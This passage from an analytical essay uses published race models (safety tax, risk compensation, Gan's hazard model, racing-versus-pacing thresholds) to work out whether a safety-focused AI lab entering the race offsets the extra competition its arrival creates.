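A leading lab might gain less than its rivals from a published method. If it has a large safety team, it may already have found something similar and kept it private, so the paper would mostly help the labs behind it. Or the method may suit the design of smaller models and work badly on the leader's.

The leader has good reason to adopt what it can. In the example, its own win is worth 0.6 before the method appears and 0.8 if both labs use it. The runner-up ends up worse off if it adopts the method, because of how the leader responds. Staying behind is worth 0.5 to the runner-up if only the leader has adopted the method and 0.4 if both have. The runner-up would do best to promise not to use the method, but the leader can't rely on such a promise because anyone can read a published paper. If the leader ran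 at full safety and the runner-up had quietly adopted the method, the runner-up could overtake at a safety level of almost 0.6. A cautious leader would assume that everyone has read the paper, which suggests that 0.8 is a more realistic result than 1.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also favour sharing safety knowledge with the leading lab, but for races in which losing labs can cause disasters too. They suggest that policymakers in such races focus on giving the most capable labs reasons not to shirk on safety, and they give this sharing as an example.

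By the same arithmetic, an entrant that keeps its safety method secret can add to the pressure to race. Suppose the cautious lab is in second place with an enmity of 0.25, 0.1 behind an ordinary leader. Without the method, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4 and not be overtaken. If only the entrant has a method that makes safety a quarter cheaper, it can win at almost the same safety level, while staying behind is worth only 0.3 to it. Its caution no longer stops it from overtaking, and the leader has to drop to about 0.23. If the entrant publishes the method and the leader adopts it, the leader can keep a safety level of about 0.53.

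### What partial adoption costs

The entrant needs a larger discovery when labs can use only part of it. With three labs, and e and μ both equal to 1, the price of safety has to fall by 25.3% for every lab. If each lab can use only half of what the method offers, because the code is missing or its models differ, the method has to cut the price by 51% for a lab that could use all of it. If each can use only a quarter, the required cut is just over 100%, which no discovery can achieve.

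The requirement is slightly less strict if some labs adopt the method fully and others not at all. At an enmity of 1, only the leader's choice matters. If there is an even chance that the leader has adopted the method, it has to reduce the burden of safety by about 42%. If the chance is one in three, it has to reduce the burden by 54%, and if the chance is below one in nine, even eliminating the burden wouldn't be enough.

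There is some reason to expect safety research to spread between firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets, and that safety research is mostly intangible. This evidence is about firms in general and doesn't settle whether the leading lab will pick up a given method, which the break-even depends on.

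### The safety tax and the case for funding a careful lab

AI researchers have a name for the price of safety. They call it the safety tax, meaning the extra cost of deploying a system that follows human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a race model around it. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all the labs, so a small lead helps but doesn't decide the race. Its safety is

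A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 3 means a 75% chance. A is how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, and α is how quickly safety grows as a lab devotes more computing power to it. θ is how much harder safety becomes as the system gets stronger, so a high θ means a heavy safety tax. θ can be negative if only safe systems perform well. For example, few people would buy a fast self-driving car that often crashed.

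A published method could raise A, lower θ, or both. Jensen and colleagues don't study either change, but their equations imply what a higher A would do when two identical labs compete and only the winner can cause a disaster. Both labs would become safer, but they would also buy more computing power for performance, because winning is worth more when it is less likely to end in disaster. Some of the gain would therefore go to speed, which doesn't happen in the simpler model with a fixed price c.

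Lowering θ could matter more in the long run. For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if θ is above α/β, where β is how quickly performance grows with computing power, and safer if θ is below it. When α and β are both 0.5, this threshold is 1. If θ is also 1, a lab that doubles both of its budgets ends up exactly as safe as before, because the added danger of the stronger system cancels the benefit of the extra safety work. If a new method lowered θ from above the threshold to below it, later falls in the price of computing would make the race safer instead of more dangerous.

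The model's other results bear on a common argument for the cautious entrant, that donors and investors make the race safer by funding the lab that cares most about safety. The model represents funding as a discount on computing power. A large enough discount to one lab, careful or not, makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can stop racing. But a modest discount can make a disaster more likely.

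The kind of caution also matters. A lab may be careful because it believes safety is difficult, while its rival thinks it is easy. Suppose A is really 10, and the careful lab knows this but its rival believes A is higher. If the rival is far too optimistic and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful lab is better. If the rival is only somewhat too optimistic, subsidising the rival can be better. When every lab adds its own independent risk of disaster, subsidising the careful lab is not always better, even if the labs' beliefs differ greatly.

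A lab may also be more careful because it thinks a disaster would be worse. Jensen and colleagues compare two labs that are identical except that one considers a disaster twice as bad, and they offer one of them computing power at half price. Under many of the values they tried, the race is safer if the discount goes to the *less* careful lab. In one of their examples, this holds however high the safety tax is. In another, with safety ten times more productive and performance half as productive, giving the discount to the careful lab is safer when the tax is high.

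The less careful lab reacts more strongly to competitive pressure, so putting pressure on the careful lab does less harm. When the research lowers the careful lab's safety costs, its rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful lab's own safety spending may not make up the difference. When the research lowers the rival's safety costs instead, the rival is further ahead and can relax, while the careful lab gives up little safety to chase it.

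This seriously weakens the argument for funding a lab because it is careful. It is less of a problem for an entrant whose value lies in what it publishes, because spillovers make safety cheaper for its rivals too. But funding a frontier lab's research also helps it compete, since it needs large models for both. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the three, suggests that conditions, such as a compute discount for labs that pass a safety audit, would probably work much better than simply changing prices. By the same reasoning, a donor could require the lab to publish its safety methods in a form that rivals can use.

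The model leaves out several things that the entrant's case depends on. Labs can't enter or leave the race, so the model can compare ways of funding existing labs but can't show what a new one does. Everything happens in one period, so knowledge has no time to build up or spread. Labs can't share what they learn, which Jensen and colleagues list as a question for later work. Computing power is the only input, although a safety team also needs skilled researchers. The labs value safety only because a disaster would harm them, so the results don't cover a lab that cares about safety for its own sake. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values rather than proving them, and they describe the claims as robust observations about the model's behaviour.

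### Assumptions most likely to break the result

The break-even of about 25% assumes that research can reduce every part of the speed that labs give up for safety. Some of that speed is lost to testing delays, which a better training method may not shorten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who holds back a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If testing delays account for half of the lost speed, and the entrant's method affects only the other half, the method has to cut that half by about 51% to break even.

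The calculation also assumes that the method improves only safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, counts safety work that also advances capability among the main complications in setting rules on safety spending. If a method raises every lab's skill by the same amount, the added skill doesn't change the gaps or the level of safety in this model, although the race may finish sooner. If it helps the laggards more, it narrows the gap at the top. In the example with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, reducing what labs give up for safety by a quarter raises the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.8. If the same method also narrows the gap by a quarter, safety returns to 0.6, and if it narrows the gap to 0.2, safety falls to 0.53.

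The argument is also weak in assuming that the number of labs stays fixed after publication, since cheaper safety methods could make it easier for another lab to start. With e and μ at 1, if the entrant's openness draws in one more competitor, so that two labs become four, the required cut rises from 25% to about 41%. The fixed-pool model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives a related reason for doubt, because extra resources per firm raise the danger in that model once the market has passed its critical size. A lab that can buy the same safety for less money is in some ways like a lab with more money, though the comparison is loose because cheaper safety also changes how a lab wants to divide its budget.

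The entrant's safety research also takes computing power from other uses. In Gan's scenario for a single lab, safety research gets 5% of computing power at full speed, half goes to capability research, and the rest goes to customers. Any increase for safety has to come from one of the other two. If a cautious lab takes computing power from its customers, it keeps racing at the same pace but has less revenue to help it raise money. If it takes computing power from capability research, it falls behind. That eases the pressure on the leader, but it also makes the lab less likely to win and less able to test its methods on the most advanced systems.

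Finally, everything above assumes that the lab with the top score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that when progress is even moderately uncertain, closely matched labs don't keep undercutting each other on safety, because they gain too little from it. They point out that leading AI labs regularly publish capability results and still invest heavily in safety, which the original model fails to predict. In their model, labs in the most uncertain races are already perfectly safe, so an extra lab does no harm and making safety cheaper doesn't help. The entrant's research matters most when a small lead is nearly certain to win, which is also when its arrival does the most damage.

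## Step three: check whether rivals spend the safety gain on speed

In step two, when safety became easier to achieve, labs became safer and did not speed up. That result doesn't apply to a method that removes part of the danger without any sacrifice, however careless its user is. A lab that gets such a method may respond by taking less care elsewhere, which is called risk compensation. If incumbents do enough of this, the entrant's research can't make up for the competition the entrant adds.

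Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, trace the idea to the economist Sam Peltzman, who proposed in 1975 that drivers required to wear seat belts would drive less carefully. Researchers have since looked for the same response in workplaces, food safety, basketball and Formula One racing.

### How a shared breakthrough can change nothing

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to AI in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Emery-Xu's CV lists as a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which built a web app for the model with Trager, introduces the app with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are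 just as risky as before.

In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can have a safer system with the same performance, or move along the new curve to one that is more powerful but less safe. To use invented numbers, a company's best product might have an 80% chance of causing no disaster, and a new method might raise this to 90%. The company can keep the product and the extra safety, or release a stronger product that brings the chance back down to 80%. If it expects its rivals to release stronger products, keeping the extra safety means losing customers.

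How much of the safety gain remains depends on where the companies start. Some may already be at a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. These companies can't turn extra safety into speed, so a breakthrough always reduces the risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the boundary. More careful companies stop short of it because they don't want the extra danger. When a breakthrough reduces that danger, they have a reason to go further, and competition can cancel the whole benefit. In an example from the app, small safety insights don't change total safety. Total safety starts to rise only once alignment is cheap enough for the companies to reach the boundary.

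So the entrant's papers may do the most good among reckless rivals and the least among fairly careful ones. Modeling Cooperation still considers safety research plausibly extremely important, and says there are at least three other ways it could reduce risk in the model. It also notes that the model ignores the possibility that a safety improvement might help researchers push the boundary outwards. In that case even companies at the boundary would use some of the safety gain to go faster, though probably less of it than other companies would.

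### Can a safety advance raise the risk?

Risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety gain, but in the puzzle above it cancels all of it. Modeling Cooperation adds that total risk can even be higher than if nobody had made the discovery, but only if the improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. It calls both assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

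*Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's paper on competing states, makes the net increase in risk seem less unusual. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or neither. In one numerical example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the risk of the most powerful version is above about 20%, neither state uses it while it is still dangerous. If the risk is below about 17%, both always use it, and in between they use it only when they are level. An advance that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore leads both states to use the dangerous version all the time instead of avoiding it, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Once both always use the most powerful version, any further advance makes the race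 safer.

The result also holds with more than two states, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it. All three researchers also worked on the safety-performance tradeoff model, so this isn't independent confirmation. But it shows that the disagreement depends on how finely competitors can adjust performance. If they choose between a few distinct versions, a small safety improvement can lead them to use a much riskier one, whereas if they can adjust performance gradually, they are more likely to give up only part of the safety gain for performance. Deciding whether to release a finished model is closer to the first case, and deciding how much testing to do is closer to the second.

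### Free risk reduction in the race model

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can reproduce the effect with one change. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the entrant publishes a method that removes a share b of whatever risk remains, at no cost in speed. A lab at safety level s used to avoid disaster with probability s. Now it does so with probability

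p = b + (1 − b)s.

With b at 0.1, a lab at a safety level of 0.8 goes from 80% to 82%, and a lab with no precautions goes from 0% to 10%.

Labs know each other's skill, and a unit of safety still costs a unit of score. To overtake a leader that is ahead by Δ, the runner-up therefore still has to go just below s − Δ. It does so if

b + (1 − b)(s − Δ) > (1 − e)(b + (1 − b)s), which simplifies to p > (1 − b)Δ/e.

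The leader can hold its survival probability at (1 − b)Δ/e without provoking an attack. Because the runner-up can't take less than zero precautions, it can't overtake a leader at s = Δ, whose survival probability is b + (1 − b)Δ. The leader's survival probability is the larger of these two values, capped at 1. As in the earlier steps, this is the safest equilibrium.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader starts at a safety level of 0.8. The last column shows what the method would achieve if both labs kept their old safety levels.

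| Share of risk removed (b) | Leader's safety level | Runner-up's safety level | Survival probability | Survival if no lab reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A method that removes a tenth of the remaining risk lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 72%. The chance keeps falling as the method improves, until b reaches about 0.29. By then the runner-up has dropped all its precautions and can't go any faster, so both labs are in the position of companies at the performance boundary, and each further improvement raises the chance of survival. It returns to 80% only when the method removes two thirds of the risk.

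The problem also arises with several small papers. Three methods that each remove 10% of the remaining risk together remove about 27% of the original risk, but survival still falls to 58%. It would take eleven such methods to bring survival back above 80%.

### Why free safety tempts a rival and cheaper safety doesn't

Before the method appears, the runner-up in this example is indifferent between overtaking the leader and staying behind. If it overtakes, it wins at a safety level of almost 0.4, which is worth 0.4 to it. If it stays behind, its payoff is half of the leader's safety level of 0.8, which is also 0.4.

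A free method that removes a tenth of the remaining risk helps most where the most risk is left. If the runner-up overtakes, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 0.40 to 0.46. The leader's chance rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, and the runner-up values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own, so staying behind is worth 0.41 and overtaking is now the better choice. To prevent it, the leader has to speed up by cutting its own safety, and the runner-up cuts its safety as well.

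A method that reduces the speed lost per unit of safety by 10% has the opposite effect, as in step two. The runner-up would have to give up about 0.44 of safety to close the gap of 0.4. A win at about 0.36 is worth less to it than the 0.4 it gets by staying behind.

Both cases depend on whether the method helps the careless lab more than the careful one. The same is true of the breakthrough in the safety-performance tradeoff model. In the app, the breakthrough makes safety fall less steeply as performance rises, so the highest-performing systems benefit most.

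### How much free safety it takes to break even

These figures are for one particular gap between the top two labs. The average outcome over all possible gaps depends heavily on enmity.

At an enmity of 1, labs don't take back any of the gain. The runner-up gets nothing from a rival's safe victory, so it has already dropped all its precautions, and the leader stays at a safety level equal to its lead. With μ at 1, the average lead once an entrant has joined n incumbents is 1/(n + 2), so survival is b + (1 − b)/(n + 2). Setting this equal to the 1/(n + 1) from before the entry gives a simple rule:

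break-even b = 1/(n + 1)².

When a third lab joins two others, its research has to remove a ninth of the remaining risk, or about 11%. That is less than the 25% from step two, though the 25% was a cut in the cost of safety, not in risk.

At lower enmity there is no such simple rule, but the same averaging gives these shares:

| Incumbents before entry | Share needed, e = 1 | Share needed, e = 0.5 | Share needed, e = 0.25 |
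|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 44% | 69% |
| Three | 6% | 33% | 60% |
| Four | 4% | 25% | 52% |

The less the labs mind each other winning, the more the entrant has to discover to reduce the overall risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a different model and similarly finds that when enmity is lower, a safety advance has to be more effective to reduce the risk. Competitors with low enmity hold back because they think the danger is too great, and a safety advance gives them less reason to. Low enmity is still better overall, as in step one, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* reducing enmity never raises the risk.

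Publishing a weak safety method can also lower the chance of survival. With two incumbents and an enmity of 0.5, survival is 58% before the third lab arrives and 47% afterwards. If the third lab publishes a free method that removes 10% of the remaining risk, survival drops further, to 45%. The method has to remove about a quarter of the risk for publishing to be better than secrecy, and 44% to offset the new lab's arrival.

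These requirements apply to an entrant that competes like everyone else. An entrant with low enmity puts little pressure on the leader, so its free method doesn't have to remove as much risk. If the two incumbents have an enmity of 1 and can see that the entrant's is only 0.25, the minimum is less than 4% of the remaining risk.

### What the result depends on

The illustration assumes that the method works at every safety level, even for a lab that takes no other precautions, and that the lab with the highest score always wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both kinds of assumption restrictive.

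The first assumption is easy to test in the example with a gap of 0.4. Suppose the method works only in systems whose makers already run at a safety level of at least 0.5. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to go well below that level, so it would lose the benefit of the method. The leader could then raise its safety level slightly, and survival would rise from 80% to about 84%. Survival would rise by the same amount if the method worked for everyone but only the leader adopted it. If only the runner-up adopted it, survival would fall to 65%, which is lower than if both did.

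The assumption that the highest score always wins is harder to defend, as in step two. When luck matters more to the result, a lab gains less by spending a safety improvement on speed. The 44% figure is therefore best read as the requirement in a race where small leads are decisive. The game is also played only once, so it can't show how much of a safety gain labs give up over months of development. Step four examines this using Gan's calibrated model.

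If the basic effect is right, the entrant must consider when to publish as well as what. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results on powerful weapons until the results are good enough to reduce the risk substantially. They could instead make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the riskier one. In the race model, waiting makes sense only when enmity is fairly low. When labs hate to see each other win, even a small free improvement makes the race safer, so the entrant should publish it at once. Enmity is hard to measure from outside, and an entrant that misjudges it could do harm by publishing too early or by waiting.

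### Telling the two kinds of method apart

Hoy and Polborn sort safety improvements by whether they make a person's own care more effective or less necessary. Better brakes let an attentive driver avoid more accidents, so drivers have more reason to pay attention. Rumble strips, the grooves that make a car vibrate when it drifts off the road, partly replace attention. A tired driver may rely on them and stop less often to rest.

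They also study a case with the same mathematical form as free risk reduction. A treatment prevents an illness in a certain share of the population, but nobody knows who will benefit. Everyone then takes fewer precautions. If each person's risk depends partly on other people's behaviour, everyone can end up worse off than without the treatment. If each person's risk depends only on their own behaviour, a better treatment always helps, even if people become less careful, because those who save the effort of being careful also bear the whole risk. The AI race is closer to the first case, because a careless lab can harm its rivals and everyone else.

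We can apply this to safety research by asking how much safer a method would make a lab that takes no precautions of its own. A ready-made filter that blocks dangerous answers before they reach the user would make such a lab safer immediately, so it is mostly free risk reduction. A tool that automates the search for flaws before release, cutting a month of testing to a week, does nothing for a lab that never tests its models. It helps a lab in proportion to the care the lab already takes, so it counts as cheaper safety.

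Real methods will often both remove some risk without effort and make further precautions easier. A filter may also save some testing, and a testing tool may come with a list of known flaws that even a careless lab can fix quickly. In the race model, as long as the runner-up still takes some precautions, a method that removes 10% of the remaining risk without effort and also cuts the effort safety takes by 10% leaves the chance of survival unchanged. If the percentage cut in effort is larger, the race gets safer, and if the percentage of risk removed is larger, it gets more dangerous. Once the runner-up has dropped every precaution, both effects make the race safer.

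## Step four: allow for the time that safety research needs

In the race model of the first three steps, each lab makes a single choice and the race ends. Research takes no time in that model, so an extra lab can make the winner more careless but can't shorten the time it has to learn how to be safe. Real safety research takes months or years, and what a lab learns on one generation of models often helps with the next. If a new competitor makes every lab finish sooner, the labs will know less about safety when they reach the most dangerous stage.

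*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument about a future in which AI systems do much of the safety research. If labs replace each model twice as quickly, they have half as long to use it for safety work, so they have made less progress on safety when they reach each level of capability. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. The cautious entrant's papers have the opposite effect, because they add to what every lab learns in the months that remain. Comparing the two effects requires a model in which time passes.

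### Safety knowledge that builds up month by month

Gan's model follows three labs month by month along a capability scale that covers their entire 18-month race. At full speed, the labs use half their computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers, as in step two. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models make research faster, so progress accelerates. The labs need about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and only 3 for the second.

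Danger here means a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Part of it comes from having a powerful model in use, and grows with every month a lab spends at that level. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies both parts by e^(−S), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With 5% of computing power on safety, S grows by 0.086 a month. At that rate, a year of research cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been, and the danger halves about every eight months.

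Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which means a 75% chance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan derives the rate of 0.086 from the group's judgment that a system of risk caps would reduce the 75% to 40%, treating that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

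That rate determines whether speed is harmful. If the three labs slowed down enough to finish a month later, the extra knowledge would lower H by about 0.108 and the longer exposure to dangerous models would raise it by about 0.026, so the delay would reduce the risk overall. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and a new competitor that made everyone finish sooner would reduce the risk.

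### Why an extra lab shortens the race

Each lab in Gan's game picks the share of computing power it gives to capability research and keeps it constant. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard when all the labs take a month longer. One lab's systems account for only 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of labs, so a lab that takes a month longer on its own lowers the total by V/N. The month costs it a fraction r of its payoff, because later money is worth less. It also costs it κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning the prize. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as these two losses together. Multiplying by N gives

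V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. The discount rate r is 0.25% a month. The sensitivity κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. It is set at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The symbol π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and the rest is what the labs keep whether or not they win. With three labs, π is 0.5, and the hurdle is 0.75% for the first term plus 7.5% for the second, or about 8.3% a month. A lab will wait a month only if doing so would lower cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

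If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. Some lab would win the prize whatever the common pace, so hurrying wouldn't help anyone win it, and the rule would reflect the whole hazard. The labs would spend almost nothing on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%.

Each additional lab raises the hurdle through both terms. Each lab then attributes a smaller share of the danger to itself and has one more rival to take the prize from. The new lab also adds to the industry's value, so the prize becomes a smaller part of that value, but (N − 1)π still rises.

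| Labs | Racing hurdle (per month) | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Adding a fifth lab changes nothing, because four labs already put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most they can after setting aside 5% for safety. Gan chose κ so that three labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The middle row is therefore an input, and the other rows are the model's predictions for other numbers of labs.

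Going from two labs to three leaves almost ten fewer months for safety research. With two labs, the safety knowledge accumulated by the finish reduces the danger to about 9% of what it would be without any research, and with three labs to about 21%. The final and most powerful models are therefore more than twice as dangerous at any given pace of advance, even though each lab's safety team works just as hard each month.

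These figures assume that the labs divide a fixed amount of hazard between them, so the third lab does harm only by speeding up the race. Gan also gives the formula for labs that each add their own hazard. For two labs, it gives a capability share of about 35% and a risk of about 56%, and for four labs the risk is about 83%. The third lab adds around 20 percentage points of risk in both versions, but in the second, much of the increase comes from having one more set of dangerous models.

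### How much faster rivals have to learn

Gan's model has no spillover, but it shows what happens when safety research becomes more productive for every lab. The entrant's papers could have that effect. The table gives the results for three labs.

| Speed of safety learning | Risk if labs keep to 50% capability research | Capability share labs choose | Risk when labs choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 75% | 50% | 75% |
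| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs respond by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. When they learn more quickly, less danger is left for an extra month to remove, so they have less reason to wait. This is the risk compensation described in step three, but it is much milder than in the example there, where a free method could leave everyone worse off. In Gan's contest, a small lead improves a lab's odds only a little, so a lab benefits less from trading a safety gain for speed.

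The break-even spillover is the learning speed at which three labs carry the same 53% risk as two did. Interpolating between the last two rows of the table shows that the labs have to learn about 1.7 times as fast, so that safety research halves the danger in less than five months instead of eight. If they kept their pace constant, 1.5 times would be enough. In the version where each lab adds its own hazard, the risk to match is 56%, and the labs have to learn about 1.6 times as fast.

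Gan gets a similar answer from a separate calculation in which every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from the usual 5% to 25% makes learning about 1.6 times as fast. The risk with three labs is then 53.6%, almost the same as with two labs at 5%. The table of learning speeds suggests a risk of about 56% for the same rate of learning. The required share gives a lower risk because it leaves labs at most 75% for capability research, less than they would otherwise choose. With a safety share of 10%, this limit has no effect, and both methods give a risk of about 68%.

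Whether the entrant's papers could make everyone learn 1.7 times as fast depends on how much dedicated safety research it does. Suppose the incumbents add its published findings to their own, with no duplication. If the entrant spends 5% of its computing power on safety, as the others do, its dedicated research produces half a unit of learning for every unit that an incumbent already has. The incumbents would then learn at most 1.5 times as fast. If it spends 25%, its dedicated research produces about 1.1 units, and the incumbents would have to be able to use a little over 60% of it to reach 1.7.

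This estimate is probably too favorable to a small entrant. In Gan's model, learning depends on the *share* of a lab's computing power that goes to safety, so a start-up that uses a quarter of its computing power for safety learns as fast as a much larger lab that does the same.

The entrant might also slow the incumbents' own learning, for example by hiring their safety researchers. With learning at three quarters of the baseline speed, the three labs go to the 95% maximum, and the risk is 89%. Slowing learning by a quarter therefore raises the risk by about 14 points, while speeding it up by a quarter lowers the risk by only 9.

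The calculation also assumes that a full-speed race is extremely dangerous. Gan reports some results for a full-speed risk of 25% as well. If the risk is below about 12%, or the race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three labs settle on a capability share of 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, which is below the 12% limit. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than a general estimate of AI risk, but readers who think it is 5% can't use these numbers.

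### When the research has to arrive

A safety discovery can reduce only the risk that still lies ahead. Suppose the entrant publishes a method that halves the hazard of every later model, and three labs adopt it at once while keeping their usual 18-month pace. If the method is ready at the start of the period, the risk falls from 75% to 50%. If it arrives after 15 months, the risk is 58%, and if it arrives a month before the finish, 65%. These illustrative figures use Gan's hazard curve.

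The late discovery does surprisingly well because the calibration, by assumption, puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which the labs cover in the last three months. If the danger were spread evenly over the scale, a method that arrived after 15 months would leave a risk of about 65%. Labs also need time to test a method and build it into their systems, so a paper published in the last month may not reach the final model.

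Gan compares ways for a single regulated lab to allocate computing power to safety, holding the total sacrifice of customer services fixed. A constant safety share of about 15% lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. A share that starts above a third and falls to 5% halfway up the capability scale lowers it to 51%. Spending early works better because early knowledge protects nearly everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when computing power is scarcer and the models are worse. The first reason also applies to an entrant with a fixed budget for safety research, which therefore has reason to spend it early and publish quickly.

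However, early research is useful only if it still works on stronger models. In one of Gan's variants, knowledge from the start of the period loses half its protective value by the end, and the full-speed risk is 87% instead of 75%. A lab that trains its own frontier models can check whether its methods still work and replace the ones that don't, but training those models also adds to racing pressure.

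### If the entrant holds back

A cautious lab might try to publish safety research without racing. Gan models three labs, where one commits to a lower share of capability research and the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained lab's capability share | Rivals' capability share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
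| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that nearly gives up capability research achieves only 27% of the reduction that a rule holding every lab to the same share would bring.

For an entrant, the better comparison is with the two-lab race before it arrived. If each lab adds its own hazard, that race has a risk of about 56%, and an entrant that does almost no capability research adds only about one percentage point, which leaves its safety papers very little to offset. At a capability share of 5% it adds about 9 points, and at 50% about 19. Nearly half of the added risk comes with the first few percent of capability research, because research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, and computing power keeps growing. A lab that spends a tenth as much as its rivals still reaches the end of the scale in about 33 months, compared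 with 18 at full speed.

Rivals may not slow down when one lab slows slightly. Their reaction depends on how large the prize is compared with the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. The calibration sets this ratio at exactly three, so a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change its rivals' behaviour. Nobody has measured the ratio for the real industry, so a cautious lab can't count on its example to affect rivals through the market.

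### A race against a moving safety threshold

Faster safety research might also change whether the labs race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two-firm model from step one, treats the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions as a threshold. The threshold advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

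In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever a firm is above the threshold. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing (keeping to the speed at which safety advances) are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

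Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, the cutoffs at g = 0.5 are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. At g = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.4, and either outcome is possible. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is possible. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing gives a firm little extra growth in exchange for the danger.

The result is weaker under the arguably more realistic assumption that the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far a firm is above the threshold. Fast safety progress then also makes racing less dangerous, because the firms never get far above the threshold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that the cutoffs for the steepness of the hazard have positive limits as g approaches 1. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, the limit of the upper cutoff is 4. If the hazard is less steep than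 that, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety research goes.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, so it races too. A cautious entrant's research could therefore move the industry into the range where restraint is possible without producing any restraint, because each firm expects the other to race. The research would still make that race less dangerous, since the firms would be closer to the threshold during it.

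Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay of L, a firm that races secretly can build a lead of (1 − g)L before they notice. With a six-month delay, that lead is three months of progress at top speed if g = 0.5, and about two and a half weeks if g = 0.9. Firms gain less from racing secretly when safety research is faster or when they tell others about models before release. Even so, in the paper's model, joint racing is an equilibrium however long the delay is.

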